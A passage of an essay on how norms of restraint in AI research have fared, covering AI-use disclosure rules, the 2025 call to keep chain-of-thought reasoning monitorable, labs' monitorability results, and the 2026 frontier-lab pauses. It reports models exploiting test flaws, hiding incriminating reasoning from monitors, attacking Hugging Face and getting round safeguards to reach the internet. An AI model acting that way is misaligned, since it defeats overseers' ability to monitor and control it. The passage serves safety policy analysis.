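Publishers have recently tested how well they can enforce a simpler rule, that authors must disclose any use of AI in preparing a manuscript. Journals began introducing this rule soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, report that every major publisher has adopted one since 2023, which they consider faster than any earlier change of its kind in academic publishing.

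Few authors comply. Only 1% to 2% of papers disclose AI use in the fields where researchers have measured disclosure. The compliance rate is higher than that, because some authors did not use AI and had nothing to disclose. But if a fifth of medical authors had used it, for instance, the measured disclosure rate of 1.5% would mean that only about one user in thirteen had disclosed it.

Authors have a good reason not to disclose that they used AI. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that readers who learn of AI assistance rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. Authors who say nothing avoid the lower rating at little risk, since editors cannot reliably detect AI-written text. Reasoning researchers would face the same incentive if they had to report that a new method made a model better at recognising tests, while their rivals could leave the measurement out.

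Castellacci and colleagues conclude that disclosure has to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. Verifiability is the hardest of these to achieve, although invented references are an exception because anyone can look them up. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers before peer review, has publicised sanctions for invented references.

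On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month, which its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The limit is easy to enforce because arXiv can count submissions and refuse the third. Total submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

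The limit may have had some effect despite the rise. October has an extra day, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years means growing about 3% a month, so growth may have slowed a little, though one month is too short to tell. The total could also keep growing even if everyone obeyed the limit, because most researchers never write three papers in a month and members of a large team may be able to take turns submitting.

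### Which measures changed the research

The evidence that review changed research is strongest for Stanford's, though it is self-reported. The panel reviewed projects while researchers could still easily change them, and the institute controlled funding they wanted. Ethics review at NeurIPS also changed a small number of papers, mostly in their data, documentation or discussion of risks.

Staged release delayed access to GPT-2 and led to useful studies of how to detect its text, but it did not change what OpenAI built next. GPT-3, which the company described in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

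The impact statements and the checklist mainly changed the documents that authors submitted. Writing a statement may have led some authors to choose a different project later, but the studies of the statements could not have detected that. Authors often did not even make the disclosures that the journals required.

Conferences have most reliably enforced their rules against obvious breaches, such as a missing checklist or the wrong format. They could detect a missing measurement of situational awareness just as easily, but they couldn't tell whether researchers had chosen a test that their model would do well on.

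## The call to keep models' written reasoning readable

In July 2025, 41 researchers asked AI developers to measure how much people could learn from their models' chains of thought, and to consider the results when training and releasing models. More than half of the researchers worked at three competing companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three have since published measurements. By autumn 2026 these showed that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor, but OpenAI still released one of those models.

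### Why a chain of thought is informative

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces its next word. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there. On a hard enough problem, it has to write down some of its reasoning. People can usually follow this text because the model learned to write from human writing.

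On easier problems a model may write out its reasoning only from habit. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues consider this habit less reliable, because a model could drop it and still do the task.

A model's written reasoning is also revealing because training that rewards only answers puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. The model may therefore write down an intention that it has learned to keep out of its answers. For instance, models have written that they were exploiting a flaw in a test or transferring money because a website told them to. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the reasoning and flag such cases. Much of the evidence that models recognise when they are being tested also comes from their chains of thought.

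An innocent-looking chain of thought does not prove that a model is safe, since it may omit reasoning that affected the answer. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can catch a model's misbehaviour, and developers could lose it in several ways:

- Long reinforcement learning rewards correct answers but not clear English, so the text may drift into a shorthand that people cannot read.
- Developers may score the text itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite.
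- The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too.
- New designs may let a model do more of its reasoning without text.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that penalising undesirable written thoughts can teach a model to hide them without removing the behaviour. Scoring the text is still tempting when it contains something alarming.

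### What the researchers asked for

Eleven of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, the UK's AI Security Institute, universities and safety organisations. None listed an employer in China. The authors spoke for themselves, not their employers. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the paper.

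Korbak and colleagues asked the developers of frontier models to do three things:

1. Develop standard ways to measure monitorability.
2. Publish the results, methods and limitations in each model's system card.
3. Consider the results, along with other evidence about risk, when deciding whether to train or release a model.

If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer considering a design without readable reasoning might reject it, or adopt it and explain why in the system card.

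The paper set no minimum level of monitorability, because nobody knew how much was enough. It also allowed developers to accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in a model's alignment, and raised the concern that a firm promise to preserve written reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

They took no position on whether companies should show users the full reasoning text. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company that expected embarrassing screenshots would be under pressure to train the text to look harmless.

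### What the labs have published

Researchers soon proposed ways to measure how easily a model's written reasoning can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate legibility (how easily a person can follow the text) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains). The paper advises developers not to train models to score well on these measures, since a model might raise its score without becoming easier to monitor.

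OpenAI introduced its own tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, and in April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and some of the code. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, also supported the norm. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends standard measurements and says monitorability should be a key metric in decisions about development and release. It also warns that commercial pressure could end monitorability.

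Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information and found that no company provided all five.

| Information | What it would show | What companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the full reasoning text and relevant design details | Whether the model still needs to reason in text | Some shared reasoning text with METR, a non-profit evaluator, in a pilot study |
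| Naturalness | Whether people can read the text | All three report it, with different measures |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer | Anthropic and OpenAI report it, with different tests; Google covers it only in separate research |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour a monitor misses | All three report it, with different tests |
| Uplift | How much the text helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions | All three report it, with different tests |

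Because the tests differ, readers cannot use the results to rank the companies. Outsiders cannot repeat most of the measurements without the full reasoning text. Companies have good reasons to withhold that text, since rivals could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as government institutes and accredited researchers.

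### Reasoning text scored by mistake

Developers have broken the norm by accident. Anthropic reported that its scoring system had received the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because its staff were unsure whether they were supposed to avoid this.

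Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argues that someone who checked 100 random examples would probably have caught the largest error. If the error affected 8% of examples, the chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the error that affected fewer than 1 in 10,000. Developers would need automatic checks to find errors that rare.

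The post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such errors. But in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally scored the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and a series of its Instant models. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI kept its policy of trying not to score reasoning text and has since added a system that automatically detects such errors.

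Preventing these accidents may not be enough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a co-author of the 2025 paper, suspects that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that the accidents are not the main cause. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answering, so training on their answers also shapes their reasoning. If he is right, a developer could keep all reasoning text out of its scoring system and still lose the ability to monitor its models through their reasoning.

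### The decline in the newest models

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra, whose system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information.

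OpenAI based its concern mainly on tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A developer can therefore report that a model behaves better but has become harder to monitor, which makes it harder to tell whether the better behaviour is genuine.

The other companies' reports are less stark. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Mythos Preview.

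Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, has found a similar trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's findings matter because the companies' own reports rest mainly on private tests.

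### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A model calculates internally with numbers, and it loses some information whenever it turns them into a word. In latent reasoning, a model carries these numbers from one step to the next without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues cited research models that do this (Hao et al., 2024; Geiping et al., 2025) and warned that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They also suggested studying hybrids that keep some of the reasoning visible.

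On 1 September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had adopted a related technique, recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. An ordinary model passes its numbers through a stack of layers once before producing each word, while a looped model repeats some of the layers several times, so it can do more reasoning between words. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the method can also greatly reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, which matters to customers who complain about the cost of frontier models.

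Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Other critics worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another co-author of the 2025 paper, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring. He and his colleagues said they had limited their use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

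The 2025 paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account, and OpenAI did at least the first two. The paper did not draw the red line that Adler described, but it did suggest that developers document any decision to release a model with a less readable design. By October, Davies and Bearman wrote, OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed which architecture Astra used.

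OpenAI has since published research on how such designs affect monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), whose authors include Korbak and Pachocki, finds that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. So does lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI cautions that these are imperfect indicators of monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

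This is a more serious problem for the norm than looped transformers. Companies could agree not to use one architecture, but nearly every developer tries to make its base models predict text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks all frontier labs to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

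Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. A strict rule against training on reasoning text would forbid this method, which is the kind of conflict feared in the 2025 paper. It is not yet clear whether the method would help with a frontier model that no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

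### Why rivals agreed, and what they changed

This norm was easy to follow in 2025. Frontier models already had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so developers gave up no performance by keeping it readable. Developers also already published system cards, to which they could add a measurement of readability. The rule against scoring reasoning text was specific enough for an engineer to check.

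Each company also benefited directly from readable reasoning, which helped developers find broken tests and catch models that were cheating in training. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

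Looped transformers and similar methods make the norm harder to follow. If a less readable model is much cheaper to run, a company that refuses to build one may lose customers to a rival that does. Davies and Bearman think shared disclosure could reassure each company that the others are accepting the same disadvantage. But disclosure can also reveal that a rival has stopped accepting it, and OpenAI's release of Astra showed the others that a company could report a large decline in readability and still release the model.

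Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Constantin adds that under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, companies report to the EU's AI Office on how monitorable their models are, so in Europe this reporting no longer depends only on the researchers' norm.

OpenAI's statement that it limited recurrent depth is the best evidence that concern for readable reasoning has changed the design of a frontier model. Outsiders cannot check how much performance the company gave up, if any. The 2025 paper may not have prompted the limit, because Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to preserve readable reasoning since its first reasoning models.

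## The frontier labs' pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their frontier training while their models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI did so several times between July and October 2026, after its models attacked another company and later got round safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic postponed its next large training run from November until at least January, without citing a particular incident. Both continued other research, and in November both released models that set benchmark records. Their leaders say that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and they want governments to help impose binding rules on the whole industry.

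### What lab employees asked for in July

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about automating AI research. They warned that once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, their abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. Society might then need more time to respond, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole.

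The lab employees asked only for the means to slow down later, whereas the biologists of 1974 had asked colleagues to put off specific experiments immediately. This made the employees' statement easier to sign for people who ran the research. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to go further and have the labs start designing the tools for a slowdown themselves before the government got involved.

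### How OpenAI stopped and restarted

Also in July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI described its response in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. OpenAI paused again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives the cause of that pause, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives its dates.

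| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face | Case by case, under new controls |
| 7 August | Work on Astra, then unreleased, that did not meet stricter security rules | Tests could not rule out a critical ability to mount cyberattacks | As each activity met the rules; many were still on hold on 18 August |
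| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack, Astra's test results and rapid progress in its research | After two weeks, though the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet | 1 October; frontier training now has no live internet access |

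None of these pauses stopped all of OpenAI's research. In August it continued with smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to gather evidence that its safeguards worked before it began the largest run. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the newly secured environments.

Reasoning models come mainly from reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's two-week pause stopped some of the training that Sahoo and colleagues worry about. OpenAI was worried about hacking, not self-awareness.

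OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By November OpenAI could also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Someone must give that order, but training jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

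OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them, much as the influenza researchers had done in 2013. Some of its conditions were more concrete than theirs, since an engineer can check whether a job is isolated from the internet. Others, such as having "more evidence of alignment" before the largest run, required considerable judgement. The August announcement named no outsider who had confirmed the pause. The evaluator METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, which is different from confirming that training had stopped.

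The August pauses kept Astra off the market only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did have critical hacking ability, meaning it could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI added safeguards and had launched the model by 11 September, nine days before the next pause began.

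### Amodei's first essay and his rivals' agreement

Around the time of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, that the labs should improve their models more slowly.

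Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

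Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

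Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights his admission that, in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed about 90 minutes later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. The lab leaders agreed in a day partly because they had no precise plan to accept, whereas Szilard spent months in 1939 trying to get physicists from four countries to agree on one. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and nobody had settled how much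 to slow down.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies.

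The accord later gained deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. A public deadline makes it harder for a company to abandon its promise, but hiring an auditor does not in itself slow training.

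### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if the improvements were not good enough by January.

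*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives the fullest account of what changed. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and limited its staff's use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. Existing models stayed on sale and smaller-scale research continued. Amodei expected that research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

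Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. This targets recursive self-improvement directly by delaying each new model's help in building the next. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

Outsiders have a better chance of checking this delay than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These organisations would monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Someone who can see that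 allocation should be able to tell whether a large pretraining run has started.

### Reviewing a method before using it

Anthropic also reportedly assesses major algorithmic innovations for their effects on alignment and monitorability before it uses them in training. This comes close to a review board for capabilities research. Unlike NeurIPS's ethics review or a safety test before release, the assessment takes place while the company can still choose a different method. Recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used in Astra, is the sort of innovation such a review would have to cover.

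Unlike a conference, a company's internal board can stop staff from using a method at all. But the company judging the method is also the one that wants to use it, and a similar conflict of interest weakened the American review of virus research. To judge how strict Anthropic's review is, outsiders would need to know who makes the decisions, what they test and which methods they have turned down.

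The word "major" could also leave a lot out, since many small improvements may together make a model harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This suggests that reviewers need to test the finished model as well as review individual methods. It does not show that the review failed, since Anthropic may have had no single method to refuse.

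Other internal reviews come later in the process. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants, though OpenAI concedes that AI cases cannot yet be as rigorous. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar review before internal use.

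Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. Turning down a promising training method is harder for a company than withholding one finished model, because it also gives up the method's benefits for every later model.

### Record scores in November

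Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, on 9 November. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Fable scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That was 5 points above the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two months earlier. At the rate Epoch had found, about 14 points a year, the record would have risen by a little over 2 points in that time.

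OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly matched Fable on Epoch's index. It was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which frontier models had scored under 1% in March, though OpenAI used a test setup adapted for its models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%.

These releases show that the frontier kept advancing on or above its earlier trend despite the autumn's restraint. The pauses may still have had an effect, because progress might have been faster without them. The releases are not evidence about Anthropic's delay, which concerns a model that the company had not yet begun to pretrain, so any effect of that delay will show up in 2027.

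### How much time the delay gains

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the pause gains very little. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and whose model suggests the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

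Amodei estimates how late Anthropic's next model will be, while Lifland estimates how late dangerous capabilities will arrive. The two estimates can differ widely because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the postponed training run can start from better methods.

The waiting period is more effective in Lifland's model. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model from January 2027. They still support the view that a waiting period slows research that would continue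 if developers only postponed one large run.

Lifland wants the labs to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and also undesirable, because it would deny people AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes developers can make AI safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Most of their disagreement stems from different views of how hard alignment is. If a year or two of extra work would solve most of the problem, as Amodei hopes, modest delays would be very valuable.

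Critics had asked for much more three years earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point, since a pause achieves little if nobody uses the time. But his approach means waiting until models are capable enough to be dangerous, which leaves less room for error than the biologists allowed themselves in 1974.

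### Doubts about the labs' motives

Some critics suspected the labs' leaders of acting in their own interest. The day Amodei's first essay appeared, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their calls would look like an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Berkowitz points out that Congress was under pressure to act before the November elections, and that publicly choosing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. Bills in Congress had given recombinant DNA researchers a similar reason to cooperate.

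Anthropic's delay partly answers Sacks, because the company acted before any law required it to and announced the decision after the election. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, when its computers would have been busy with later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving many researchers off capabilities work, which is a sacrifice whenever it happens. A third thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. OpenAI's motives are also hard to separate from its circumstances. Siddiqui reports that it was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position gives up less by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

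The stock market adds another pressure. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later, Amodei told the new shareholders that the next model would be late. That is some evidence that the company will accept a financial cost, though six weeks is too short to show much about how investors will react to a long delay. Altman, by contrast, had said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

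Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) likes the idea but notes that applicants may praise such practices mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI sooner. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks the company's influence on safety has justified this.

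### What the labs want from governments

Amodei's second essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The law would also impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, or its training and use inside a company. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is immature.

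Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes. Mowshowitz agrees with both. But a month earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he had criticised a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill for overriding so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

OpenAI also wants government help. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the labs to act together and for governments to change the labs' incentives and make them easier to monitor and coordinate. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and raising the limits as safety improves. They argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable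 AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post. Developers would first have to show that people could still monitor a model adequately, but the plan does not yet specify the first limit or how a lab would pass the check.

The labs may need the government's permission to coordinate, as well as its pressure. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like such a restriction, even if its purpose was safety. Physicists and biologists did not face this problem when they agreed to hold back papers or experiments, because they were not companies selling competing products.

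Competition from China limits what American law could achieve. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that Chinese labs were also having second thoughts.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains a proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki for each lab to adopt the same limits individually, without a joint agreement. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. A lab would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published his company's figures on 4 December, but he also described drawbacks to basing limits on loss.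 Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would leave a lab free to keep improving its models' reasoning after pretraining.

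## Why some of these norms held and others did not

Norms of restraint have mostly held where few groups could do the work, everyone could tell what the norm forbade, and waiting had few downsides. These conditions usually occurred together, so we cannot tell from these cases which mattered most. Evidence from the chemical and nuclear industries suggests that disapproval from colleagues is not enough once people can gain by breaking a norm, and that someone must be able to inspect for violations and punish them.

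### The cases compared

"Backing" in the table means a funder, institution or law that stood behind the norm.

| Norm | Could people define the hazard? | Groups able to do the work | Cost of abstaining | Backing | Condition for ending | Defectors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy pact, 1939 | Disputed | A handful in four countries | High: credit and funding | None | None | Joliot's group refused to join | Collapsed within weeks |
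| Fission paper review, 1940 | Yes | Few; most papers went through one journal | Moderate: delay, but authors kept their dates | National Research Council, without legal force | None fixed | One accidental lapse | Held |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Yes, by materials used | Few, but growing | Months of delay | None at first, then NIH grant rules | An international meeting | None known until the grant rules | Held, then became regulation |
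| Cryptography review, 1981 | Disputed | A few dozen researchers | Low: authors could ignore advice | National Security Agency, without power to compel | None | Unknown | Little effect |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Yes, but for one virus | Few | A year of delay | US funders | 60 days, with no test for restarting | None known | Held, then ended without agreement on the risk |
| No edited babies, 2015 | Yes | Many | High for anyone seeking fame or a business | Weak rules in China, a budget ban in the US | Safety and broad agreement, with no judge | He Jiankui | Broken within three years |
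| GPT-2 staged release, 2019 | Vaguely | Several | Low | None | OpenAI's judgement | Brown researchers, who had never agreed to it, released a similar model | Nine months' delay |
| NeurIPS impact statements, 2020 | No | Thousands of authors | About an hour's writing | The conference | None | Many wrote very little | Replaced by a checklist |
| No mirror life, 2024 | Yes for the organism, disputed for its parts | None yet | Low | Several funders | Compelling evidence of safety | None known | Holding |
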